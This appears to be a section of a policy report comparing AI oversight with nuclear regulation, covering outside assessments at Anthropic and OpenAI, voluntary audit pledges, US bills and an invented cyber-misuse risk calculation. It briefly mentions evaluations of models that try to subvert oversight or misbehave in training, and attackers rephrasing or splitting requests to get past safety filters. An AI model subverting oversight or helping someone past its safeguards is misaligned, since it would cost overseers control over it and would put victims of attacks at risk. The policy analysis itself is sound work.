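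METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list important evidence that it could not discuss.

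At the same time, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much as in a dispute about the colour of a nuclear violation, the two sides have similar views of the overall danger but disagree about which side of a line it falls on. If the best evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, but a regulator could if the law let its staff read the unredacted version.

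OpenAI has taken a more restricted approach. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle would give OpenAI time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. A delay can be reasonable, because publicising an unrepaired weakness may be dangerous. But a developer that chooses both the questions and the rules has more control over its review than a nuclear licensee, whose reviewers must use a standard that a committee wrote.

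OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors:

| Assessor | Work |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for misaligned behaviour |
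| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 100 person-weeks, compared with 10 to 16 for the peer review of an operating reactor. Some of the difference arises because Apollo will run its own experiments, while nuclear reviewers mainly examine documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. This visit is the closest of the four to a nuclear peer review, because Transluce will judge the company's evaluations as well as its model.

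*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

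Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company. Goodfire's help may make the models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent review.

### Auditors without a common standard

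Four more companies have now promised some form of outside audit. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on AI, and in December they agreed on dates. The deadlines, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, apply to SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
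| End of December 2026 | A safety-monitoring team of its own, an outside auditor, and a published schedule for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic in-house standards for those controls and, if possible, a meeting of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the standards for the controls exist, and those standards are internal, so six auditors could apply six sets of rules. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes one purpose of the controls as ensuring that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that two auditors could interpret very differently.

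Starting audits before a standard exists is not necessarily a mistake. Reactor owners' groups also began peer reviews before the ASME standard existed, but they shared a programme. The six AI companies could do the same by asking their auditors to use one list of questions and report failures in a common form.

An AI regulator could copy peer review sooner than the other measures, because reviewers are already at work. It would need to add common criteria, a rule for closing findings and its own right to read the findings in full. It could also correct a weakness of the nuclear version by sending two teams to review the same model separately. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may notice where they treat the same problem differently, but it could tell others only if its agreements allow it.

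### A regulator's own model

The NRC could build its SPAR models cheaply because it had standard event trees, the licensees' PRAs, a national laboratory and long records of equipment failures. An AI regulator would need some equivalent of each.

Governments have general tools for comparing risks. Touzet and colleagues mention the UK's National Risk Register, which uses standard scores to place threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. The register is useful for deciding which threats deserve attention, but a regulator could not use it to estimate how much a particular AI model adds to the threat of cyberattack. Nuclear regulators use SPAR models to make that kind of estimate for a broken diesel generator.

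American legislators are focusing on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
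| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three would require the government to keep a quantitative model of AI risk. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving the government independent information, because its staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them. But most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and developers might replace their models more than once in that time.

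The quality of the tests will also depend on the testers. A proposed federal check before release would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the check would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with each release. The institute also questions the assumption that private assessors should do the work. Because there are about five developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

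A government could still build part of a risk model now. For misuse, it would probably rely less on developers for data than the NRC did on licensees, which it had to ask how long their batteries would last. AI developers know the most about their own safeguards, but police forces and intelligence agencies are likely to know more about how many criminal groups exist, how often they attack and how much damage they do. Those figures are also much the same whichever company built the AI model, so the regulator could keep them in one master list, as Idaho National Laboratory does for pump failures, and ask each developer only for the figures specific to its own system.

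Incident reports would help keep the list current. The SPAR models began as simplified event trees for studying real events at plants. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act included incident reporting, independent audits and risk-management frameworks. If a regulator wants its own model, the reporting rules may be as valuable as the tests.

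### An invented misuse case

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer and the regulator both estimate the harm from criminals who break into company networks and demand a ransom. They use the four types of factor in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but every number here is invented:

expected harm per year = criminal groups × attacks per group per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

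| | Without AI (both agree) | With the model: developer | With the model: regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Attacks per group, per year | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.08 |
| Harm per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm, per year | $100 million | $144 million | $480 million |
| Increase due to the model | | $44 million | $380 million |

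The totals differ by a factor of 3.3, but the increases differ by a factor of 8.6 because the developer and the regulator both subtract the same $100 million from their totals. If the regulator allows an increase of up to $100 million a year, the model is within the limit by the developer's figures but above it by the regulator's.

To find why their estimates differ, the two sides swap one factor at a time, as the NRC's staff did with groups of assumptions in the 20-reactor trial. The developer expects more groups and the regulator expects more attacks from each, but both arrive at 1,200 attacks a year, so swapping those two factors together doesn't change either estimate. If the developer adopts only the regulator's figure for an attack's chance of success, its estimate of the increase rises from $44 million to $380 million, so that factor accounts for the whole gap.

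"Chance of success" is still too broad to test, so they break it down further. Both think that an attack succeeds 2% of the time without help from the model and 10% of the time with full help:

chance of success = 0.02 + share of attacks that get full help × (0.10 − 0.02)

The developer estimates that 5% of attackers would get past its filters, because the filters blocked 95% of the harmful requests in a test. The regulator estimates 75%, arguing that a criminal who is refused will rephrase the request, split the job into innocent-looking pieces or open another account. The risk model requires the share of attackers who are stopped, which the test of individual requests didn't measure.

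The regulator only needs to know whether determined attackers get past the safeguards more or less often than one time in six, the share at which the increase reaches $100 million. Running the filter test again would not help. The regulator should ask for a trial in which professional penetration testers, who break into systems to expose their weaknesses, each plan a realistic attack with as much time as a criminal would have. If 17 testers in a row failed, that would be fairly good evidence for the developer, because it would happen only about 4.5% of the time if the true share were one in six. If half of the testers succeeded, the increase would be about $260 million, and the regulator would have good grounds to refuse.

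A test of this size can work because the disputed probability is large. Like the Halden simulator study, it could not measure a very rare event.

The calculation also treats each tester as independent, which could be badly wrong. If someone publishes a way around the safeguards, every criminal group can use it at once, much as contaminated fuel can stop both diesels. Suppose the developer's 5% is right for ten months of the year, but a published technique works every time during the other two. The average share rises to about 21%, and the increase grows to $120 million. The regulator should also ask how long earlier techniques worked before the developer blocked them.

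Neither side has questioned the 10% success rate for an attacker with full help. If both took it from the developer's own trial, their agreement doesn't confirm it, just as a SPAR model doesn't confirm a battery life taken from the licensee. If the true rate were 30%, even the developer's estimate of the increase would be $104 million. Outside evaluators could repeat the trial, but someone would have to think to ask them, because comparing the two models shows only where their numbers differ.

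The developer may have a cheaper option, similar to the portable generator in the diesel example. It could limit the most dangerous features to customers whose identity it has checked. If that cut the regulator's share from 75% to 10%, the increase would fall to $68 million on the regulator's figures. The two sides could then stop arguing about the filters, though the 10% would still need to be roughly right.

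### The case for structure without good numbers

Real analysts may not have reliable values for any of the factors in the invented case, especially for risks without a history. But a regulator has to decide anyway, and a vague judgment contains the same assumptions in a form that nobody can check. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that AI assessments often rest on assumptions that no one has written down. In the example, the most useful result was a question about persistent attackers, which the two sides would have found even if all their dollar figures had been wrong by the same multiple.

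Nuclear experience supports this up to a point. The Individual Plant Examinations helped licensees find weak points, and the differences between teams mattered more only after the NRC attached numerical limits to PRA results. Broad bands like Wisakanto and colleagues' make the uncertainty more visible, but the two sides would still argue about which band applies if, for example, the boundary were at $100 million and the developer estimated $44 million and the regulator $380 million.

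A structured risk model can also create false confidence about scenarios it omits. This danger is greater for AI than for a familiar type of reactor, because new capabilities may create routes to harm that did not exist when analysts listed the scenarios. A regulator should treat the list as unfinished and require developers to revisit it when an AI model gains a new capability, rather than wait for the next annual review.

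Another reason for caution about numerical limits is that, for now, an AI regulator would have less protection than the NRC against errors in risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. The NRC considers safety margins and defence in depth alongside a PRA, so an error in the PRA need not lead to a bad decision. AI developers can offer few comparable guarantees because nobody fully understands how their models work. Touzet and colleagues want more research on systems that engineers could prove safe, which could provide such guarantees.

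Regulators could set some firm rules without such proofs. They could require a developer to monitor every internal use of a model, or to keep a person in charge of specified decisions, and inspectors could check compliance. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require set levels of human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow. Regulators would still have to judge where to set those limits, and could use a risk model to help. But once they had set a limit, a developer could not avoid it by submitting a more optimistic estimate.
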